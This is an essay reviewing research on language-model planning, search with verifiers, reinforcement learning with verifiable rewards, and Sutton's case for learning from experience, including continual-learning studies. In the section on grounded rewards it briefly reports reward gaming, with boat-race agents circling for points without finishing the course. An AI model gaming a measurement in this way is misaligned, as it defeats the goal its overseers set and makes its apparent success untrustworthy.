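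Whether the argument holds depends on what "retrieval" means. If it means reusing only wording and templates, the claim is testable, and it is false for the strongest models. If it means using any method that training has left in the weights, even a general algorithm, then every trained system retrieves, and so does a mathematician who uses a proof technique from a lecture. No test result could then count against the claim, and it would no longer imply that there is anything language models can't do.

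An intermediate version of the argument, which does make predictions, holds that a model has many procedures and can combine them to some extent, but has no general search to fall back on. Such a model should do well where training offered many checked examples, as in mathematics and programming, and worse elsewhere. It should also fail rather suddenly when a problem exceeds the lengths it handled in training, a limit Kambhampati calls the inference horizon. Bohnet and colleagues saw Gemini 3 Pro behave this way on the largest Blocks World problems, where it switched from perfect plans to no valid plan. But many of its failures came near its maximum output length, so a system that searched properly within the same limit might fail in much the same way.

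A model that retrieves rather than reasons should also be bad at noticing that a problem has no solution, because that requires reasoning about all possible plans. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) reports 360 runs on impossible tasks, and the systems recognised the impossibility in 32 (8.9%). More than a third of those successes came from a single task in which no gripper could pick up a ball. The prediction held for older systems, including GPT-4o, which is well behind current models, but it still needs to be tested on new ones.

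People often plan without guarantees, so Kambhampati's demand for them is separate from the question of whether language models can plan. He is right that a language model can't certify its own plans, and he recommends pairing it with a program that checks them.

Disguising names has become a weak test because it barely affects the best models' performance. A better test would keep the names and change a rule. If the table has room for only three blocks, the textbook procedure for Blocks World fails when it requires putting down a fourth. A model that depends on that procedure should then start to produce impossible plans, while a model that can search should find a longer plan that works.

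## Searching for solutions with a language model

When the table has room for only three blocks, the textbook procedure stops working, and finding a plan requires solution search. Computer scientists describe such a problem by its starting state, the actions available in each state, the new state each action produces, and a goal test for whether a state solves the problem. In Blocks World, a state is an arrangement of the blocks, and the goal test checks whether it contains the required tower. If every state offers b actions (the branching factor) and a solution takes d actions (the depth), there are up to b^d paths to try.

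With 10 actions at each of 20 steps, there are 10^20 paths. A computer that tested a billion of them per second would need more than 3,000 years. If a guide eliminated eight of the ten actions at every step, 2^20 paths would remain, or about 10^6, and the same computer would test them all in about a millisecond.

The guide can be useful without having the solution, but it must keep the right action at every step, which is hard over a long path. If only one 20-step path works and the guide keeps the right action 95% of the time, the path survives with a probability of 0.95^20, or about 36%. At 99% per step, the probability is about 82%.

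A language model can guide the search because its probabilities for the next piece of text also rank the possible next actions. The main ways of building such a search differ in what does the checking and in whether it happens during training or while the model is in use.

### Guess, check and try again

The simplest method is repeated sampling, in which the software asks the same question k times and keeps any answer that passes a check. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

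1 − (1 − p)^k

For p = 0.01 and k = 256 independent attempts, the chance of at least one right answer is about 92%. A model that is nearly always wrong can therefore solve most problems of this kind if a verifier can recognise the right answer. The 256 attempts contain two or three right answers on average and more than 250 wrong ones. Without a verifier, picking one at random gives a right answer 1% of the time, the same as asking once. Majority voting, which returns the most common answer, helps only when the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one.

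Tree search checks partial answers so it can abandon a bad start early. The model proposes several next steps, something scores each one, and the software continues from the most promising and backs up when a branch fails. In Tree of Thoughts, a well-known version from 2023, the language model also does the scoring. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, object that the tree is mostly a way of generating varied prompts, which its designers set up by hand for each problem. The one clear reasoning task in Tree of Thoughts was to make 24 out of four numbers, which simple arithmetic can check. In Kambhampati and colleagues' experiments, the model's own criticisms were often wrong.

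The same group had GPT-4 colour the points of a network so that no two connected points had the same colour. It was no better at checking colourings than at producing them. It did worse when it criticised and revised its answers than when it answered once, because it failed to recognise correct colourings and moved on to wrong ones. This is strong evidence against self-checking in GPT-4, but little evidence about models that have since had years of training on checked answers.

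Kambhampati's alternative, called LLM-Modulo, leaves the checking to outside software:

1. The model reads the problem and proposes a complete plan.
2. A translation step, which the model can also perform, puts the plan into the format that each critic needs.
3. Hard critics test whether the plan is correct, for example whether each action is possible when its turn comes. Soft critics assess matters such as style.
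4. A controller combines the objections into a new prompt. The feedback can be as brief as "try again" or can list every error.
5. The model proposes another plan, and the loop continues until all the hard critics accept one.

Such a system is sound, meaning that any plan it returns is correct, if its hard critics are sound. It is complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists, which depends mostly on whether the model can propose the right candidate.

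With up to 15 rounds of feedback, the loop solved 82% of ordinary Blocks World problems, compared with 34% for GPT-4 in one attempt. On the disguised problems, it reached only about 10%. If GPT-4 had a 34% chance on every ordinary problem, 15 independent attempts would have solved 99.8% of them. With a 4% chance on every disguised problem, 15 such attempts would have solved nearly half. The loop fell well short of both, so on many problems GPT-4 must have had almost no chance of proposing a correct plan for the verifier to select, and the feedback didn't help enough.

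Evolutionary program search applies the same idea to a population of programs. The software runs and scores each program, keeps the best, and produces variations on them. In Google DeepMind's FunSearch, a language model writes the new programs. A numerical score makes the search easier than a pass-or-fail test, because the software can keep a program that is slightly better than the one it was based on, even if it is far from the goal.

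Evolutionary search can also work without a language model. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a system that contains no neural network. They tested it on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier ARC Prize test that requires solvers to infer a hidden rule from a few before-and-after pairs of coloured grids. It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time on each. Combined with the neural system that won the previous year's contest, it scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard, which Case and Danger report as better than either system alone. A hybrid's results can therefore come partly from the search itself, especially when people have built suitable concepts into it, as they did here.

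### Moving the search into training

All of these loops leave the model's weights unchanged. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the results of a similar loop to update the weights. The reward r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training adjusts the weights θ to increase the expected reward, J(θ) = E[r], averaged over the training problems and the model's responses.

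A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of responses to each problem and compares each reward with the group's average:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

Here r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Implementations add a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero. Suppose two of eight responses are correct. Then r̄ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so each correct response gets an advantage A of about +1.73 and each wrong one gets about −0.58. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so training also reinforces any useless or mistaken steps in a correct response.

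If all eight responses are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a blind spot, since the model gets no signal from the problems it can't yet solve. If each response has a 1% chance of being correct, about 92% of groups of eight contain no correct response, and if the chance is one in a million, only about one group in 125,000 contains a correct one.

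Kambhampati's group describes RLVR as applying LLM-Modulo during training instead of during use. The description fits, and it explains the method's limits. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out, RLVR works only where something can check the output objectively, and even there the reward usually captures a narrow idea of quality.

### New abilities or more reliable old ones?

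If RLVR can only reinforce what a model already produces, it might never add an ability. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. To estimate it, researchers sample n responses, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that k responses drawn from the n include a correct one:

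pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For example, if one of four responses is correct, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%.

Reward-trained models solved more problems than their base models when both had only a few attempts at each problem. But with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and overtook them on every mathematics benchmark that Yue and colleagues tried. With 128 attempts, a base model with 32 billion parameters could solve about 9% more of one benchmark's problems than its reward-trained version. The likely reason is that training concentrates probability. For example, suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training raises one rate to 90% and lowers the other to zero. The average score for a single attempt rises from 5% to 45%, but with 256 attempts the base model almost certainly solves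 both problems, while the trained model solves only one.

A model with hundreds of attempts may hit on a numerical answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the workings for the hardest grade-school problems that the models had solved. The base model had produced at least one valid derivation for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They also saw the crossover in programming, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible. So the finding is sound for these models, which had at most 32 billion parameters and modest amounts of training.

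In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined what the training changed inside a model of 1.5 billion parameters. Short training mostly strengthened internal features related to layout, such as step breaks and answer markers. When the researchers added those features directly to the base model, its score under strict formatting rules rose from 5% to 19%, slightly above the trained model's 17.5%. But a further 2,000 steps of training raised the share of correct answers, whatever their format, from 30% to 41%.

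The opposing evidence began with ProRL, a method that prolongs reinforcement learning. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), ProRL extended what a model could solve on tasks where the base model did poorly, which were puzzles with letters arranged in two dimensions. *RL Grokking Recipe* used artificial families of programming problems that require strategies absent from the training data, and training in stages led a model to solve one family completely. Cai and colleagues raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points across five base models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. But each round of their method began with a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 problems near the model's limit. Reinforcement learning made the new methods reliable after the teacher had introduced them.

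Studies of whether models learn to combine skills have found similar results. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that had seen examples of two-part problems learned from rewards to solve chains of three to five parts. Without those examples, it didn't improve, even though it could do each part separately. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found more transfer in Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic. Their models learned to solve puzzles with more numbers than those in training, and with solution structures that hadn't appeared there. *OMEGA* (2025) reports large gains on single mathematical skills, including nearly 70 percentage points on one type of geometry problem, but only a limited ability to combine them. Models seem to combine their existing skills better when they have already seen similar combinations.

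Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same limit holds for agents, which take many actions in each attempt. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, they trained a model with 7 billion parameters to answer questions using a search tool. Some questions required chained lookups, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts at each question, the trained agent solved 81 of 100 chained questions and its base model solved 77, while both solved 84 of 100 pure mathematics problems. The paper calls this a real expansion, specific to chained lookups, but the figures don't support so strong a claim. The trained agent solved five chained questions that the base model did not, and failed one that the base model solved. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a fifth of the time. The agent also made the same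 gain on questions with two independent lookups.

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. On four interactive benchmarks, trained agents stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew. But when the trained and base models faced the same situation, the trained model chose the better action less than half the time (47% in a programming task and 43% in a grid game). It was better at recovering from mistakes. After the researchers inserted a wrong action, it chose the better next action in about two thirds of cases. The overall advantage shrank or disappeared when the agents had only a few turns, which left little time to recover.

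Zhu and colleagues also found that most of the trained model's individual actions were plausible under the base model, although the base model was far less likely to produce a whole successful sequence. A model that takes the right action half the time completes a 20-step task about once in a million attempts, and even 256 attempts give it only a 0.02% chance. At 90% per step, it succeeds in 12% of single attempts. Training that only makes an existing ability more reliable can therefore let an agent complete tasks that it couldn't complete in practice before. On long tasks, what an agent can do depends largely on its reliability at each step, so the dispute over pass@k is most meaningful for short problems, where a few hundred attempts can uncover most of what a base model can do.

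### Is the written reasoning a search?

Reasoning models write phrases such as "wait, let me try another way", which look like a search backing out of a dead end. Kambhampati's group has tested whether such text has to mean what it seems to mean. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained on mazes, each paired with a record of the steps that a standard search algorithm took to solve it. In one version of the experiment, the researchers paired each maze with the record for a different maze. The resulting models solved new mazes about as well as those trained on the correct records. Accuracy dipped only when the training set mixed correct and mismatched records.

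The length of a record was also an unreliable guide to how much searching a maze required. A model trained on complicated mazes often produced extremely long records for an open space without walls, where a real search would finish almost at once. The researchers suggest that a consistent pattern in the text helps the model, whatever the text means. The experiments show that intermediate text can be useful without being a valid search, but they used specialised models on a narrow task, so they can't show that a large model's intermediate text is meaningless.

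Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied general-purpose reasoning models in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, the source of the estimate that 30–60% of written steps have minimal effect. They slightly changed the numbers in a step and measured how far the model's confidence in its original answer moved. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with those steps altered too, and averaged the two effects. In a version updated for 2026 models, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, an open model, had almost no effect on mathematics problems. Removing the least influential half of the steps largely preserved accuracy, at least in the model they tested this on, but removing the most influential steps quickly reduced it, so part of the text does affect the answer.

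Steps that don't affect the answer aren't by themselves evidence against search. A chess program examines many positions, and slightly changing its evaluation of most of them wouldn't change its move. But steps that verify an answer should affect it, and some didn't. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, the researchers altered the earlier numbers but left a correct verification step in place, and the model still gave the wrong answer.

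### The Illusion of Thinking

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), published by Apple in June 2025, is the best-known criticism of reasoning models. It tested models including DeepSeek R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four kinds of puzzle, each at increasing sizes. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. Ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models on easy puzzles, reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both solved almost none of the hard ones. As the puzzles approached the size at which reasoning models failed, those models also began to write less, though they were well below their output limit.

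Giving the models the solution algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help, so the difficulty was in carrying out the steps rather than finding them. On easy puzzles, Claude's intermediate text often reached a correct solution early and then continued with wrong ones, whereas a search with a reliable goal test would have stopped at the correct one.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the language model Claude Opus, made three main objections. First, the models reached their output limits or stopped because a full list of moves would be too long. Second, some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible, because six or more pairs of people can't cross under the rules in a boat that holds three. Third, several models succeeded when Lawsen asked for a short program to print the moves for 15 disks.

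The second objection was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped those puzzles in a revised version, but they noted that the models had already failed with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Their answer to the first is also persuasive. With eight disks, which need 255 moves, the first illegal move typically came at around move 40, long before any length limit. They answered the third by saying that programs for the Tower of Hanoi are probably in the training data, so producing one is weak evidence of reasoning. That's true, but the puzzle itself has the same weakness, because someone who knows the standard method has no choices to make. A long Tower of Hanoi therefore tests careful execution and hardly tests search.

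Nor does a sudden collapse require a sudden change in how the model reasons. Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time, regardless of the number of disks:

| Disks | Moves needed | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

A constant error rate alone can produce a steep fall in accuracy at about the puzzle size where the real models failed. But it doesn't explain why Claude sometimes failed earlier on a larger puzzle than on a smaller one, or why the models wrote less.

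In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves at a time, which removed the problem of length, but the model still had trouble with Tower of Hanoi from about eight disks. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, it succeeded with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three. Very few sequences of moves solve those smaller puzzles, so a weak searcher would be likely to fail on them. They call such models "stochastic, RL-tuned searchers".

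All of these models are now old. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that models from GPT-5.5 onwards no longer have the problem. The newer planning results support his claim, at least on execution. Gemini 3 Pro's shortest plans for more than 100 blocks contain over 200 actions, and a model that got each action right 99% of the time would complete 200 without a mistake in only 13% of attempts.

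### Where the credit belongs

When a model succeeds inside a loop, one way to estimate what each part contributed is to change that part and keep the rest. The LLM-Modulo results allow a rough version of this. Adding the verifier and its feedback more than doubled GPT-4's score on ordinary Blocks World problems, but the same verifier helped little on the disguised ones, where the model's guesses were much worse, so both the verifier and good guesses were necessary. In the example with 10 actions and 20 steps, the guide removed all but about one in 10^14 of the paths, which no verifier could have done.

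Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, argues in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* that Apple's results show language models are no substitute for conventional algorithms. He also doubts that they lead directly to general intelligence. He concedes that many people also fail at the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, but replies that general AI should combine human adaptability with a computer's reliability. This is a reasonable demand of a finished system, but a weaker objection to using a language model as one part of it, since the model can call a conventional algorithm when necessary.

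Kambhampati holds the component view. He told Marcus that language models' failure to learn algorithms reliably is "not a complete deal killer", and in their design he and his colleagues give the model most of the creative work. He and Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine that the best systems work partly because ordinary software guides them and checks their output. If so, people should credit the whole system rather than attribute its guarantees to the model.

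Bubeck, who defends something like the basis view, rejects the idea that outside software explains the successes. He said that OpenAI's model solved a well-known geometry problem in 2026 through its own reasoning, without a proof checker. This counts against the claim that a model always needs a verifier while it works. But reasoning models owe much of their skill to the verifiers used in training, and mathematicians still had to establish that the proof was right.

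Language models can also help build their own verifiers. In a test on travel planning, Kambhampati and colleagues found that, with light human supervision, language models could write the code for many of the critics and list which critics the task needed. The critics are still a separate part on the component view, whoever writes them, but on the basis view a model that can build its own verifier for a new task has supplied the missing part itself.

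## The argument that intelligence needs learning from experience

A verifier gives a language model the result of its own attempt, which pretraining text lacks. Richard Sutton, who invented several of the main methods of reinforcement learning and won the 2024 Turing Award, thinks learning from such results is the core of intelligence, so he rejects language models even as a starting point. He argued this in September 2025 in *Richard Sutton*, an episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast.

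Sutton defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a world. He argues that a model that imitates text learns what people did in various situations but not what happens when it acts, so nothing in its training defines a right action. After release, the model doesn't change when something unexpected happens, even though the world is too large for anyone to teach it everything in advance. He concludes that researchers should begin with systems that learn from their own experience for as long as they run.

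### Goals and ground truth

Patel suggested that a language model does have a goal, which is to predict the next token. Sutton replied that this isn't a goal about the world, because the tokens arrive whether or not the model predicts them. A reinforcement learner can judge its actions by how much reward they lead to, and can use the same standard to test any advice that people have built in. A model that has only imitated text has no such standard, and Sutton said that without a ground truth, what it has learned doesn't even count as prior knowledge.

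This is a fair description of pretraining, but reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards does define a right answer. Patel pointed to models that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton accepted that such a system has the goal of finding a proof, but compared mathematics to planning with known rules. He said that in the empirical world, an agent has to learn the consequences of its actions.

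His reply leaves a narrower premise, that language models have goals only where somebody has built a checker. This premise is weaker for software, since a coding agent often can't deduce what an unfamiliar program will do and has to run it. Outside such settings the premise is stronger. Transformer notes that animals cope with open-ended situations where it is hard to tell which action deserved a reward, and that models still struggle with them.

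Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, propose a way to go beyond checkers that people build. They expect AI to move from an "era of human data" to an "era of experience", in which agents learn mostly from data that they generate by acting. Such an agent would learn from one long stream of experience and carry lessons over from month to month. Its rewards would be "grounded", meaning that they measure the consequences of its actions. A person who eats a cake and says whether it was good gives a grounded reward, while a rater who only reads the recipe is prejudging it. Silver and Sutton argue that prejudgement limits performance, because an agent can't discover a strategy that its raters undervalue.

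For a user who wants to get fitter, they suggest a reward based on heart rate, sleep and step counts. A neural network would weigh these signals according to the user's goal and adjust the weighting when the user was dissatisfied. This answers the objection that most real-life tasks have no automatic check for success, but the feedback is slow. Software tests give results in seconds, while resting heart rate takes weeks to change and can change for many reasons. Agents can also find ways to score well on a measurement without achieving the intended goal. Transformer describes an early OpenAI experiment in which agents in a boat race drove in circles collecting points and never finished the course.

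### A useful start or a wrong one?

Patel's main reply was that imitation makes some of a model's first attempts right, which gives trial and error successes to reinforce. The arithmetic supports this. Training by reward needs an occasional success, and a network that picked each token at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in 10^47 attempts.

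AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go without human games, didn't have this problem. When a program plays Go against itself, one side wins even if both play at random, so the program can learn from the first game. Few jobs provide a useful signal that early. AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for formal mathematics, began with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning. Silver and Sutton present it as an early product of the era of experience. It did generate about a thousand proofs for every human one, but it also began with human examples, the kind of start that Patel was defending.

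Sutton's objection to such a start comes from his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", which argues that methods that improve with more computation have repeatedly beaten methods that rely on human knowledge. He told Patel that beginning with human knowledge doesn't have to be bad, but in practice always has been, perhaps because researchers become attached to it. For example, AlphaZero outperformed its predecessor AlphaGo, which had used human knowledge. But this generalisation about researchers is weak grounds for dismissing a method that has made so much progress, and Sutton himself said later in the interview that a pattern from the past 70 years needn't hold for the next 70.

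The two also disagreed about children. Sutton sees infants learning by trying things, since nobody can show them which muscles to move. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that seal hunting in the Arctic involves so many steps that no one could work it out alone, so the young have to copy their elders. Sutton agreed about seal hunting but called copying a small addition to trial and error. He thinks understanding a squirrel would take researchers most of the way to understanding people. That may be true of brains, but it is a poor guide to the order in which machines acquire abilities, since they could do Olympiad mathematics before anyone had built a machine with the abilities of a squirrel.

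By 2026 Sutton's position sounded softer. He had left Keen, game programmer John Carmack's company, to start Oak Lab. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, says the new lab aims to build AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts. In *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a podcast by the venture capital firm Sequoia, Sutton said that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends" and that language was 20% or a quarter of intelligence. His co-founder and former student Khurram Javed said that any amount of pretraining was fine, and that the big disagreement was only about what happens afterwards.

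Many people who see large language models as a basis for general agentic intelligence could agree with that. But Javed doesn't think developers can convert existing models. He would train a new foundation model from scratch, with algorithms that learn how to learn while they acquire knowledge.

### An agent's first month at work

The remaining premise is that deployed models don't learn. Sutton told Sequoia that nobody could claim PhD-level expertise for something whose weights never change. His hosts objected that chatbots remember facts about their users. Javed answered that extra context changes a model's state but not the model itself. But in a footnote to their paper, Silver and Sutton write that a reinforcement learning algorithm may adapt by any means, including in context. The practical questions are how much each kind of adaptation can do and how long it lasts.

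| Where the lesson is | How long it lasts | Main cost | How the agent loses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | Until the software trims or clears the text | Processing the text again in later calls | Newer material pushes it out |
| External files | Until someone edits or deletes them | Writing, finding and rereading notes | It never made the note, can't find it, or trusts an outdated one |
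| Weights | Until later training disturbs them | Training, and a separate version for each user | New lessons interfere with old ones |

Suppose a furniture shop uses an agent to handle refunds. On its first Monday, the agent refunds £340 for a scratched table. The manager reverses the payment and explains that refunds above £200 need a photograph. Over the following weeks, the job also involves many things that nobody explains, such as which courier writes "damaged" when it means "late".

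If the correction stays in the context window, the agent can apply it to the next customer. But suppose each working day adds 100,000 tokens and the window holds a million. The window is full after ten working days, and after twenty, half of the month's text no longer fits. The correction about photographs came on the first day, so software that drops the oldest text first will drop it in the third week.

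A note in a file avoids this. "Over £200, ask for a photo" takes about a dozen tokens to reread, and the manager can open the file and correct it. But the agent has to realise that the rule is worth writing down and look for it at the right moment. If the manager raises the limit to £300 and the agent adds a second line without deleting the first, the file contains two conflicting rules. The agent may never record the courier's odd use of "damaged", because it might not have noticed the pattern in any single case.

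The shop could instead update the model's weights every night from the day's cases. The rule would take up no space in the context window, and the model might also learn the unstated pattern. But the agent might apply the rule too broadly and demand photographs of tables that never arrived, and the manager couldn't fix this by deleting a line from the weights.

The shop would also need its own version of the model, which is what Javed wants. He contrasts this with the approach of Cursor, a company that makes programming tools. Cursor updates the weights of its autocomplete model based on how people use it, but each update pools data from many users, so one shop's rule about photographs would have little influence.

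### Context against weights

Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, compared two of these routes directly. They gave Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, 109 tasks in four settings:

- 22 bugs in one code library
- 21 jobs in a suite of apps
- 22 measurements in a simulated laboratory
- 44 faulty queries to one financial database

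The agent received the tasks within a setting one at a time, in five different orders. It made 16 parallel attempts at each new task, and only these counted towards its score. It could then learn from them, and from any further rounds on the same task, before receiving the next one.

Without learning, the agent succeeded 28.8% of the time. Keeping transcripts of earlier attempts in the context window raised this to 49.4% under the best of four policies for choosing transcripts. Also updating the weights with GRPO, a reward-based algorithm that compares attempts within a group, raised it to 51.6%. In a second method of updating the weights, the model learned from a copy of itself that had seen a successful attempt or the feedback. Combining this method with transcripts had mixed effects.

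The transcripts also led the agent to look up less about its surroundings and finish sooner, but it often skipped inspecting the current task or checking the result. Adding GRPO restored some of the checking while keeping the lookups low.

These results are evidence against the claim that a model with fixed weights can't learn on the job, at least over short periods. They are weaker evidence about learning over a career, because the longest stream had only 44 tasks, and learning from context should work best before the window overflows. The agent also got 16 graded tries at each task, which someone working in a refunds department would rarely get.

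Even a perfect memory would solve only part of the problem. *Learning on the Job* (2026) studies agents with fixed weights on 97 simulated banking tasks, where the agent's instructions don't include the bank's policies. The best published success rates were around 25% for a single attempt. When the essential documents were in the prompt, the best models still succeeded only about 40% of the time. Most of those remaining failures can't have come from failing to remember or find a document.

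Researchers are building more tests of this kind. *The Agent's First Day* (2026) simulates a workplace trainee in 50 changing scenarios and measures success day by day. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) lists others covering forecasting, databases and sequences of issues from one code repository. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) freezes every model's weights and lets only the harness carry information between tasks. This design can show whether notes are enough for the work, but not how a network that kept learning would have performed.

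### Forgetting

Training a network on something new often makes it lose older abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) measured this using invented facts, for example that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on twenty facts, one at a time, without resetting the weights between facts, then asked it about the first nineteen. Some questions required applying a fact, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel could hold liquid nitrogen.

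When the training repeated each fact as the same statement in two formats, the model answered 1% of the questions correctly. With 24 varied examples per fact, including paraphrases, questions and consequences, it answered 46% correctly. The original model scored 91% when given the relevant fact in its prompt. That score isn't strictly comparable because the marking was more lenient, but the model did far better with facts in its prompt than with facts learned in training.

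Oddly, how well the model retained a fact depended on how it learned later ones. In a separate experiment, O'Neill and colleagues taught a model one fact and then ten more. If the later ten used repeated statements, accuracy on the first fell to 8–9%, however the model had learned it. If they used varied examples, it stayed at 44–48%. For the refunds agent, this means that an update using repeated statements in week three could damage what it learned in week one, even if it had learned that from varied examples.

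In 54 cases from the repeated-statement training, the model failed every question about a fact but still gave the sentence stating that fact a higher probability than it had before learning the fact. Typically, 69% of the original increase in probability remained. Some forgetting may therefore be a failure to use knowledge that is still in the weights.

That is mildly encouraging for Sutton, who calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". He proposes two changes. The system would learn a separate learning rate for each weight, so that a new example changes a few weights substantially and the rest very little. The network would also keep receiving new units with random weights, because ordinary training gradually uses up the random variety a network starts with. Sutton and his colleagues published an algorithm for the second change, continual backprop, in Nature, and he hopes to combine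 the two over the next couple of years.

Calling the problem "curable" is a forecast until someone tries the combination on a model as broad as today's language models. O'Neill and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, a penalty that pushed successive updates towards different directions in the network, but it helped little. Accuracy on the harder questions was 46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without it.

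Pretraining also seems to help with continual learning. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), a paper about robot control, summarises earlier studies in which pretraining reduced forgetting in language models but didn't eliminate it. If that holds more widely, pretraining on text is a better starting point for continual learning than Sutton suggested in 2025.

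### How much experience?

The complaint that AI needs too much data is separate from the argument that intelligence needs learning from experience, because a system could keep learning all its life and still learn slowly. Waymo's driving software, which isn't a language model, does learn from experience. But a learner driver with 50 supervised hours at an average of 30 miles per hour covers 1,500 miles, and Waymo's 200 million miles are roughly 130,000 times that distance.

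The ratio overstates the difference. A teenager arrives at the first lesson with many years of practice at seeing, moving and guessing what other people will do. Waymo's 200 million miles also include all the driving its cars have done since they became good at it. But even if the ratio were a hundred times smaller, the cars would still have needed more than a thousand times as much driving as the teenager.

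Machines can also share what they learn. A million new drivers who each need 1,500 miles of practice must drive 1.5 billion miles in total, whereas Waymo can copy its software into another car. Sutton told Patel it was a huge saving that a digital mind could learn something once and pass it on.

Copying doesn't help with knowledge that only one workplace can supply, so data efficiency matters most there. The refunds agent will see perhaps a few hundred cases in its first month. It can learn a rule from one correction in context. When models learned by updating their weights, even the better method of O'Neill and colleagues took 24 examples per fact, and the model then lost about half of what it had learned. Current models can therefore learn quickly but only briefly retain what they learn, or learn slowly and retain it unreliably. People seem able to learn quickly and remember reliably, which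 is the best evidence that current models are missing something.

Reinforcement learning from scratch would not necessarily learn as efficiently as humans do. AlphaProof generated 100 million proofs, which is no closer to human efficiency than a language model's training on trillions of tokens. When Patel asked whether rewards carry enough information for an agent to learn a job, Sutton answered that an agent learns from everything it senses, mainly by building a model of what its actions cause.

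### A company without human data

David Silver, Sutton's former student and the leader of the AlphaZero work, has committed most fully to learning from experience. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation, Europe's largest seed investment. Four of its six new co-founders had worked with him at DeepMind, three of them on AlphaStar, which beat top players at the video game StarCraft II.

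The company wants to build a "superlearner". Huang and Lin of Sequoia, one of its investors, summarise the method in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as "No pre-training. No imitation." Index Ventures, another investor, writes in *The Superlearner* that the system should eventually rediscover language, science and mathematics for itself and then go further.

FutureSearch's *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?* found no paper, demonstration or benchmark result from the company, so there is nothing to test yet. It notes that the company's computing cluster only started running in June 2026. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, expects the first public result around November 2027 and gives a 51% chance that it will come from games or simulated environments.

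Ineffable has advertised for a "Simulated Universes Engineer", but starting an agent in simulation would be hard to reconcile with Sutton's views. He told Sequoia that any simulation is "microscopic" beside the real world, and Javed complained that people have to notice and repair a simulation's mistakes. An agent that learned in a simulated universe would also have no reason to speak English, so it would need to learn from people before it could work for them.

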